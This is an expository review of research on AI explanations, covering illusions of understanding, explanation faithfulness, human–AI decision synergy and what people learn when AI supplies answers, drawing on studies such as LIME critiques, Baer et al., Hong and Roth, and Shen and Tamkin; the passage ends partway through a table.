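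Thurston learned this from his own career. As a young man he proved one result after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began leaving the field. He thought they left partly because his papers were hard to learn from without knowing how he thought about the subject. People also wanted to work things out for themselves, and he seemed to be solving all the problems. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background, and other people went on to prove many results.

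Hundreds of machine-produced results may help mathematicians understand much more than before if they find new methods in them and teach these to each other. But if the results just settle questions that people would have learned from answering, mathematicians may understand little more, even though the literature will contain more true theorems. We can't tell which is happening by counting the proofs a computer has checked.

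### Illusions of understanding in science

In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They had read researchers' proposals for using AI to search the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and judge papers. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, they describe three mistakes that scientists could make as a result:

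- They could fall for the illusion of explanatory depth, because they have a tool that predicts something well.
- They could think they are considering every reasonable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- They could think an AI tool has no point of view, when it reflects the views of the people who built it and supplied its data.

Psychologists could make the second mistake by using Centaur. A psychologist who tests her ideas on simulated participants will tend to choose experiments she can write out as text. If most psychologists do this, they may stop studying how people move or behave in crowds, without deciding that these subjects are unimportant. Messeri and Crockett compare this to planting a single crop, which yields well but is vulnerable to pests.

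Their article is an argument rather than an experiment. The best evidence that people make the first mistake is the small effect in which people rated their own understanding higher after reading that scientists understood something. But most of those people were members of the public, and scientists can test what they think they have found. Vafa and colleagues, for example, didn't take their network's accuracy as proof that it had discovered gravity.

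Scientists have always depended on knowledge they don't have themselves. A biologist can use a microscope to understand cells without being able to explain its optics, but she can ask someone who can. If nobody understands how a network reaches its predictions, the scientists who use it have no one to ask, so the microscope example gives less reason to think that an opaque model can help them understand the world.

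In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than research that didn't. Messeri and Crockett would expect this narrower range, but the study doesn't show that AI caused it, since scientists may turn to AI mainly in fields that already have plenty of data. The range of topics also doesn't measure how well anyone understands them.

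Researchers could test for the first mistake directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would give some scientists an accurate model of something they study and give others no model. Both groups would rate how well they understand it, then explain it and predict the results of new experiments without the model. If Messeri and Crockett are right, the scientists who had the model will rate their understanding higher but do no better on the explanations or predictions.

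## Do explanations of an AI system help people understand it?

Explanations of an AI system help some people predict what it will do, but many people learn little even from a completely accurate explanation. Some critics think most of these explanations can't provide understanding, because they describe a different model from the one that made the decision.

### Explaining one model with another

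Many AI explanations come from a second, simpler model. To explain a refused loan, a popular program called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, for example with a higher income or a smaller debt, and records the opaque model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports which inputs have the largest weights.

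The simple model can closely match the opaque one near the original case but be far off elsewhere. Suppose the opaque model scores applicants by squaring their income in tens of thousands, so that an income of 3 scores 9. A simple model that approximates it near that point is 6 × income − 9. At an income of 3.1, the simple model gives 9.6 and the true score is 9.61, but at an income of 6, it gives 27 and the true score is 36.

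The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to such explanations in 2019. Páez quotes her claim that "explanations must be wrong" in *Axe the X in XAI*. She argued that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the same as the model, so nobody would need both. She recommends using a simple model from the start where it is about as accurate as a complex one. Other critics call these explanations rationalisations, like the reasons a person invents after acting on impulse. Boris Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such explanations produce only "ersatz understanding".

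Rudin's argument shows that the second model must leave something out or get something wrong. Some philosophers reply that idealised scientific models do this too, and people still learn from them. For example, biologists use a model to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. In the model, bats meet repeatedly in pairs and do best by helping those that help them. The model falsely assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but these assumptions remove complications that would hide the benefit of returning favours. Similarly, LIME sets the influence of minor inputs to zero and ignores most of what happens inside the network, which lets a person see what made a difference to the decision.

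This is a good reply to the claim that a false explanation can't help. But it gives less reason to trust any particular explanation, because chemists know roughly when a simple gas law stops working, while a refused applicant usually doesn't know when LIME's approximation stops working.

Páez accepts part of the reply: he thinks a simple model of the whole system, such as a small decision tree, can be "true enough" to provide understanding, because a person can follow its other branches to see what would have happened with different inputs. He is more doubtful about explanations of single decisions, which show that an input mattered but not why. Many of them also treat the inputs as independent. For example, an applicant may learn that a higher income would have got her the loan, but if she changes jobs to earn more, she will also have a shorter record with her employer.

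Páez cites experiments to support his doubts. Alqaraawi and colleagues found in 2020 that maps of the important regions in an image helped people very little in predicting a network's output for new images. In a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, rule-based explanations helped people identify the decisive factor in a system's advice but didn't help them predict its advice in new situations, and counterfactual explanations didn't help with either task.

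### A test with known explanations

In a typical forward simulation experiment, people first see inputs with explanations and the system's outputs. They then see new inputs with explanations and predict the outputs, which the researchers have to hide so that people can't just copy them.

People can score well at predicting an AI system's output without understanding the system. If it is good at recognising dogs, they can predict its output by recognising the dogs themselves and ignoring the explanations. A comparison group without explanations reveals this. It is harder to detect people who, like the man who trusted his barometer, have learned a cue that correlates with the output but don't know what determines the output.

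In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by using material people have no intuitions about. They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of wiggly lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line moved up and down at random, but the researchers had added a peak somewhere along it for Class A or a valley for Class B. The random movements produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed an explanation to know which one determined the class. The explanation was a coloured band over part of the line, which showed people where to look but not what to look for.

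Baer and colleagues simulated the AI by deciding the classes themselves, so they knew exactly which part of each line a correct explanation should highlight. About a quarter of the participants saw the highlighting in the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 lines, finding out the AI's classification after each, and then predicted its classifications of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an average score of 50%.

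| Correctness of the explanations | People | Average accuracy | People who later named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons of accuracy before collecting data. People did worse with 70% or 55% correct explanations than with fully correct ones, and worse with 70% than with 85%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the results were consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about two. Going from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten points or more.

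They take this as a sign that explanations stop being useful below a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. But a steady decline could produce the same pattern. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the second, which left it only 4.4 points above guessing, with little room to fall further. Because everyone had an explanation of some kind, we also can't tell whether the worst ones contained too little information or drew people's attention away from the right part of the line.

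Individual results varied widely around the averages. Of the 51 people given fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others did little better than chance. When the explanations were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

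It isn't clear why so many people failed with perfect explanations. Some may not have known what to do with the highlighting. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, six of the 51 described only the coloured areas, not the line underneath.

### Right predictions and wrong rules

The answers to that question also show how well forward simulation measures understanding. Baer and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory, so its results are less certain than those of the planned comparisons.

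Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 lines correctly from fully correct explanations, 12 correctly said that the AI looked for peaks and valleys, nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers across the experiment included the line's overall trend and the position of the highlighting. With fully correct explanations, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule got at least 16 lines right, compared with only eight of 17 with 85% correct explanations.

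The nine people with the wrong rule may have learned to associate a certain look with each class, without knowing what the AI relied on. Or they may have known the rule and struggled to put it into words, as some managers of the simulated sugar factory apparently did. A single question can't distinguish between these possibilities. A better test would include lines on which the two rules disagree, such as a Class A peak on a line that falls steeply overall, because someone who really used the trend would get these wrong.

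The experiment also made the imaginary AI easier to understand by making it always right. Anyone who learned its rule learned the true difference between the classes. Users of a real system may have to distinguish its rule from the true difference, as with the network that used snow to tell wolves from dogs.

### Overconfidence about AI systems

In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues tested whether the illusion of explanatory depth extends to AI explanations. Participants without technical training received explanations of individual predictions and had to work out from them how the model behaved in general. They thought they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

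In the later experiment by Baer and colleagues, this overconfidence depended on the quality of the explanation. With fully correct explanations, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% correct explanations, 37% still agreed, although that group's predictions were barely better than guesses.

People's ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to their own accuracy. When the explanations were fully correct, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.43, depending on the question, similar to what researchers found for people's ratings of their knowledge of bicycles. When the explanations were less accurate, most of the correlations were close to zero. These analyses were exploratory too, but if they hold up, the feeling of understanding an AI system is least useful when the explanation is wrong. This is a serious problem because users normally cannot check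 whether an explanation is right.

### Projecting one's own reasons onto the system

People have to interpret an explanation before they can learn from it, and they may do so by imagining how they would have explained the decision themselves. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) formulated this idea mathematically in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They propose that people initially expect an AI to make the same decisions they would. When people see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible decision, and shift their expectation toward the decision whose explanation matches best.

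Suppose someone has to guess whether a network labelled a picture "toaster" or "quill", and a map highlights the parts of the picture that influenced it. According to the theory, her support for each label is

*P* × exp(−λ × (1 − *s*))

where *P* is how likely she thought the label was before seeing the map, and *s* is how similar the map is to the one she would have drawn for that label, from 0 to 1. The number λ determines how quickly her support falls as the maps become less alike. As with Bayes' rule, we then rescale the results to add up to 1.

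If she sees mostly a toaster, she might start with a probability of 70% for "toaster" and 30% for "quill". Suppose the highlighting falls mainly on a feather in the corner, so that *s* is 0.2 for "toaster" and 0.8 for "quill". If λ is 3, her support is about 0.064 for "toaster" and 0.165 for "quill". After rescaling, "quill" has a probability of 72%.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 pictures, 59 of which the network had mislabelled. One group of 41 people guessed the network's label without an explanation, and another 46 guessed with a map. The researchers estimated *s* by having other people mark the regions they thought were important for each label.

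Without maps, people chose the correct label 73% of the time, even though the network had usually got it wrong. The theory predicts this, but people would also do this if they assumed that computers are good at recognising pictures. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because people find the pictures easy themselves.

The maps improved the accuracy of people's guesses by about 14 percentage points for pictures the network got wrong, and slightly reduced it for pictures the network got right. So the maps were most useful when the network did something people didn't expect. But people guessed less accurately with a map than without one on 33 of the 89 pictures.

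Across pictures, the theory's predictions of how often people would guess correctly correlated at 0.86 with the actual results. Yang and colleagues hadn't planned to calculate this figure, and it is partly due to the theory starting from how other people answered without maps. Their planned comparison is better evidence that the theory captured something about how people used the maps, because the full theory predicted people's answers more accurately than the answers given without maps did alone.

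*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes a small study of what people do when an explanation doesn't match anything they would have said. Participants saw highlighted words that a model used to identify fake reviews, some of which made no obvious sense as clues. When people couldn't interpret the highlighting, they either ignored it or invented reasons that had no basis in the model's behaviour. Inventing reasons fits the theory that people project their own thinking onto the system, but ignoring the highlighting fits less well, since the theory implies that all such highlighting affects people's beliefs.

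The researchers then gave participants descriptions of broader patterns that a language model had suggested in the language of fake reviews. Eight participants began to reason about these patterns instead of single words, and people could compare the model's reasoning with their own. However, a suggested pattern can make sense of the highlighted words even if the model doesn't respond to that pattern.

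### Written reasons from language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which seems much easier to follow than a coloured map. They can write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning, or give reasons afterwards.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes the faithfulness of a written reason from its plausibility (whether it makes sense to a reader) and its utility (whether it helps the reader do something). A model might approve a loan because of the applicant's postcode but write that it did so because of her steady income. That reason would be plausible but unfaithful, and the reader could not tell this from the text.

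Researchers have good grounds to doubt that a model's written reasons are faithful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could change a model's stated reasons without changing its predictions. If an answer stays the same however the reasoning before it is changed, the answer doesn't depend on that reasoning.

An unfaithful reason could still help people predict a model's decisions. If steady income appears in the model's reasons whenever it approves a certain kind of applicant, readers can use this to predict what it will decide. Hong and Roth therefore tested whether written reasons help people predict a model's answers, without assuming that the reasons were faithful.

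In one study, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, after seeing its answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", they might have to predict its answer about a sports car. They did this first without the model's reasons and then with them.

The reasons made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth conclude that written reasons consistently improve predictions, but a two-point gain in a study of this size could easily be chance. The effect also varied by type of question, with accuracy rising from 76% to 82% when the second question included extra background facts and falling from 56% to 54% when another language model, GPT-3.5, had written it.

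People's comments suggest why GPT-4's reasons helped only sometimes. When GPT-4 stated a general criterion, readers could apply it to the new question. In other cases the reason was persuasive but irrelevant. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a convincing detail leading someone to abandon a correct prediction.

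Hong and Roth also had language models predict the answers. Written reasons raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Step-by-step reasoning helped them no more than reasons written afterwards. But these models agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Researchers who use language models to judge whether an explanation is helpful could therefore greatly overestimate how much it helps people.

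Predicting a model's answers is only one way for readers to show that they understand its reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests whether readers can tell which steps depend on which. Readers see one step of a model's reasoning, four earlier steps, and what the later step would change to if one of those four were removed. They have to choose the earlier step whose removal would cause that change. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The researchers determine the correct answer by removing a step and seeing what happens, so readers can't succeed just by finding a connection that sounds logical. Even a perfect score would only show that a reader knows how parts of the text affect each other, not how the model produced it.

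Readers may also want to know whether the reasoning is sound. In an experiment in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people check a language model's solutions and, if they think one is wrong, identify the step with the error. Part of this task concerns the problem rather than the model. A reader who finds a wrong date in the third step has good reason to distrust the answer, but the model might have given the same answer with the correct date.

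## Do AI explanations lead to better decisions?

AI explanations can improve decisions when they make a system's advice easy to check, but most that researchers have tested have helped little. People often respond to an explanation by accepting more of the advice, including wrong advice.

### Measuring human–AI synergy

Suppose a person gets 70% of decisions right alone, an AI system gets 80% right alone, and the person gets 77% right with the system's advice. The person has gained seven percentage points, but the system alone would have done better. Human–AI synergy means that the pair does better than either would alone, so researchers compare the pair with the better of the two. Here, synergy is minus three percentage points.

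For yes-or-no questions, we can work out where the 77% comes from:

pair's accuracy = (share of advice that is right × how often she follows right advice) + (share that is wrong × how often she overrides wrong advice)

If an AI's advice is right 80% of the time, and a person follows 90% of the right advice and overrides 25% of the wrong advice, their combined accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 77%. The person follows the other 75% of the wrong advice, which is called overreliance.

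Suppose an explanation makes her more trusting, so that she follows 96% of the right advice but overrides only 10% of the wrong advice. The pair's accuracy rises to about 79%, even though she catches fewer errors. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that an explanation helped someone judge the advice. If she instead followed 95% of the right advice and overrode half of the wrong advice, the pair's accuracy would be 86% and synergy would be positive.

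### Seeing how a model works

An early series of experiments tested whether people decide better when they can see how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people saw how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from what they saw of the model.

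People guessed each prediction before seeing it, a test of forward simulation. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed best, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. They should have followed the predictions more closely, because on ordinary apartments people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone.

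The test ended with two unusual apartments. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both models predicted far too high a price because they added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see that figure, which might have alerted them to the problem, corrected the prediction less than people who saw only the output. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the model's workings made larger errors on it than those who didn't.

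Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices closer to the American average and got much the same results. They suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, and two further experiments support this. People who saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes better if they had first estimated the prices themselves. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, seeing the workings made almost no difference to how much people corrected the prediction.

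### A system no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies that found a benefit from explanations had used systems much more accurate than the people they advised. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the system alone 87.0%, and people with the system's help 74.6%. In such a study, an explanation can improve people's scores just by making them follow the system's advice more often.

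They therefore chose questions on which the system did about as well as people. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the system was right 84% of the time. The third task used logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), on which the system scored 65%. Some people worked alone, some saw the system's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. Each group had about 100 people.

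In all three tasks, people working with the system did better than either people or the system alone, but explanations didn't increase this gain. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, and people who saw the system's answer and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words supporting the answer scored 88%.

Although the averages were similar, explaining the system's answer on the beer reviews and logic questions tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is unsurprising for the logic questions, because one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every wrong choice. On the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were obvious to most people, who may have become warier after seeing a few.

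Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments for both answers when the system was unsure. People agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw a version with highlights chosen by a person found the system useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the system's confidence.

### Making mistakes cheaper to find

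People may accept wrong advice from an AI because checking it is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as doing the task alone gives them no reason to stop relying on the system.

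Suppose a person earns 50 cents for a right answer and the AI system is right 80% of the time. If checking the system's answer always led to the right one, it would be worth 0.20 × 50, or 10 cents on average. Someone who would pay 15 cents to avoid the effort of checking won't check. If an explanation makes checking easier, so that she would pay only 5 cents to avoid it, she will. But if a right answer earns only one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and she won't check with or without the explanation.

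The researchers tested this idea with 731 people in five experiments. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was usually set to be right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", did not reduce it, presumably because following them through a large maze is tedious. In one version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. Overreliance also fell when the researchers raised the bonus for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents.

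These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. Anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong without knowing anything about the AI, and the researchers made sure every wrong suggestion had such a path. A list of the inputs that counted most in a loan decision gives the reader much less to check, and it may look sensible even if the system relied on the wrong things.

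The cost–benefit account also implies that people will check a more accurate system less. If the system in the example were right 95% of the time, checking would be worth only 2.5 cents. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua that fits this prediction, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time spent less time on the task and did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time.

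### Feedback and the average over many studies

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together on tasks ranging from classifying images to writing code. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the system at the task, the combination did better than people alone. When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone. Neither explanations nor information about the system's confidence made the combination outperform the better of the two.

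Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and found that most people had little opportunity to learn when to trust the system. The typical study consisted of about 30 questions in a single session, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten of the 74 studies included groups that received outcome feedback.

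The table gives the average synergy as *g*, the difference in performance between the pair and the better of the two working alone. Under the statistical model, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

| What people received | Effect sizes | Average synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, with or without explanations | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback, with or without explanations | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
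| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback could make explanations more useful. Someone who sees highlighted words and later learns that the system's answer was wrong can start to recognize what the highlighting looks like when the system makes mistakes. Without feedback, they can only judge whether the highlighting seems reasonable. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. This is less surprising given how slowly people learn from outcome feedback alone in cue-learning experiments.

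However, this comparison can't show that feedback caused the higher synergy, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks or systems. For example, the experiment by Bansal and colleagues combined feedback with explanations and found positive synergy, but it also used a system about as accurate as its users, which leaves more room for synergy. Synergy was about as high for people in the experiment who received feedback without explanations.

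Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by adding other features of the studies to their analysis. The direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 versions, which makes their account more credible, but the analysis can't adjust for differences between studies that nobody recorded. The figure of 0.30 is also uncertain, because it comes from 24 effect sizes in at most ten studies and its interval includes zero.

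The benefit of feedback could also be larger than these averages suggest, because most of the studies reported only average performance over the whole session, including the early questions, before people had time to learn. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had question-by-question data, people learned to follow a better system more closely over time, but only when they had information that helped them tell when it was right.

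Researchers could test the effect of feedback by randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help much more when people also get feedback.

### Written explanations and used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's written explanations with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each person looked at the photographs, specifications and asking prices of 16 cars and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high.

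OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised the participants. The researchers chose the cars so that its advice matched the judgement of human experts 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw written explanations of the advice. Nobody received outcome feedback.

| | Without written explanations | With written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
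| Made the right decision | about 62% | about 65% |

People who saw explanations followed right advice more often, but they were no better at overriding wrong advice. Their rate of overriding it fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Their decisions improved because most of the advice was right and they followed more of it. They would have scored 75% by following all of it, but even the most successful group averaged 66.9%, so every group did worse than the AI alone (negative synergy).

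Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two further GPT-5.1 assessments of each price, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers made the overall advice right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it. Yet when the assessments agreed, participants who saw them followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The share of right advice that people followed rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

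People may have treated the two assessments as independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share the same mistakes. Mishra and colleagues suggest a more general reason why neither the assessments nor the explanations helped people catch errors: they described how the system reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. In the maze experiments, by contrast, people could compare the drawn path with the walls.

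Written explanations seem to have been more useful in an experiment by Spatola that Buijsman describes. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to after it became less accurate. Perhaps the explanations helped because people could check the reasoning against the puzzle, whereas a car buyer who reads that the mileage justifies the price can't check that without knowing what similar cars cost.

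### Is accuracy all that matters?

If explanations rarely help people catch errors, perhaps we should stop asking for them and choose the most accurate system. Alex John London argued for this in medicine in 2019. Doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked, and people aren't very good at explaining their own decisions, so London saw no reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard. He warned that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one could leave diseases undiagnosed or expose patients to unnecessary tests. If an opaque system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 scans and an explainable one makes 80, choosing the explainable one could give 30 more patients wrong results.

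Buijsman replies that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decision, because in high-stakes settings a person usually decides after seeing the system's advice. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, slightly worse than the 55.5% scored by people without the system, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with it. The recruiters had the opposite problem, paying less attention when their system was more accurate.

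Someone who puts accuracy first could answer that the system should decide by itself. The used-car experiment supports this, since every group did worse than the advice it received. Negative synergy is a reason not to combine a person with an AI system, but we can't infer from it which of them to remove.

The argument for keeping a person involved is strongest when a system may encounter unusual cases. The apartment models priced ordinary apartments well, so testing them on ordinary apartments would not have revealed the problem with the three-bathroom one. Buijsman also argues that people affected by a decision need to know the reasons for it to challenge it, and that the law often requires human oversight, as the European Union's AI Act does.

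However, even if people are needed to catch errors, explanations may not enable them to do so. Buijsman admits that the evidence is limited. He thinks that current AI explanations mostly fail to make systems understandable, so experiments with them provide little evidence about the effects of real understanding. This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the benefits of better explanations largely untested. He also concedes that there is no objection, on grounds of outcomes, to an opaque system that leads to better final decisions despite people's mistakes in using it.

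London and Buijsman could therefore settle much of their disagreement by measuring the accuracy of final decisions, not just the accuracy of an AI system on its own. A hospital could compare doctors alone, the system alone, and doctors using the system with and without explanations, on both ordinary and difficult cases.

Buijsman also recommends giving AI systems jobs in which nobody has to decide whether to accept their conclusions. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about a patient. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results she understands. A health insurer uses a system to approve straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the system's help.

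In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the same scans independently, and a woman had further tests if either found something suspicious. This method found more cancers than the usual one, in which two radiologists examine each scan. If, for example, the radiologist and the system each missed 20% of cancers and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 4% (0.20 × 0.20). In practice, some cancers will probably be hard for both to detect, so the benefit will be smaller. A false alarm from either one can also send a healthy woman for more tests.

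## What do people learn when an AI supplies the answer?

People often learn little when an AI supplies the answer, even if an explanation comes with it, and some later do worse on their own than people who never had the AI. They tend to learn more when the AI gives them information and leaves them to work out the answer. To measure what people have learned, researchers have to test them without the AI.

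In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. People answered the first question without help. On the second, they sometimes had help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. The third, again without help, tested whether they had learned the fact.

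The Meal Assistant gave a different kind of help in each of three experiments. In the first, people saw its recommendation and an explanation before they answered. In the second, they answered, then saw both and could change their answers. In the third, they saw only the explanation ("Avocados are a significant source of fat") and had to work out the answer. For other facts, the same people answered without AI, then either found out only whether they were right or also read the explanation.

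The table shows learning as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who goes from 50% to 60% correct has gained 10 of a possible 50 points, or 0.20.

| Help from the Meal Assistant | People | Learning with this help | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from an explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
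| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while they had it, but only the explanation on its own taught them more than being told "right" or "wrong." Gajos and Mamykina found the same thing when they repeated that experiment with new participants.

People may learn more when they have to reach the conclusion themselves, because they can follow a recommendation without thinking about the reason for it. If they are given only the fact about avocados, they have to find the meal that contains avocado and work out what the fact implies. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation. People who saw only their position on a map learned more about the route than people who also saw arrows showing where to turn, though both groups found their way equally well.

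The more surprising result is that people learned so little when they answered before seeing the recommendation and explanation. They may have simply accepted or rejected the recommendation. But people did learn when they read the same explanation as feedback on their answer, so the order alone can't explain the result. Perhaps they paid more attention to an explanation when they were told definitively whether their answer was right than when it came from an AI that might be wrong.

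The Meal Assistant was always right, although the instructions warned that it might not be, so we don't know what people would have learned from its mistakes. Gajos and Mamykina also tested the three kinds of help on different groups of people, and in the third experiment the screen drew more attention to the explanation. The whole session typically took six minutes, so we don't know how long the learning lasts. These explanations also contained a fact about food that people could use again, whereas a list of the inputs that influenced a loan decision may not contain any reusable fact.

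### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied learning on the job by recruiting 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, that would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio.

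The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Programmers with the assistant were only about two minutes faster on average, which could be due to chance. But all 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

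The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks. The typical programmer ran into three without it and one with it. Some of these errors were instructive. For example, the quiz covered the word "await", which tells a program to run an operation and wait for the result, and Python gives a warning if a programmer forgets it. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, so the difference between them is less certain than the overall gap.

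They also watched recordings of the programmers at work and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
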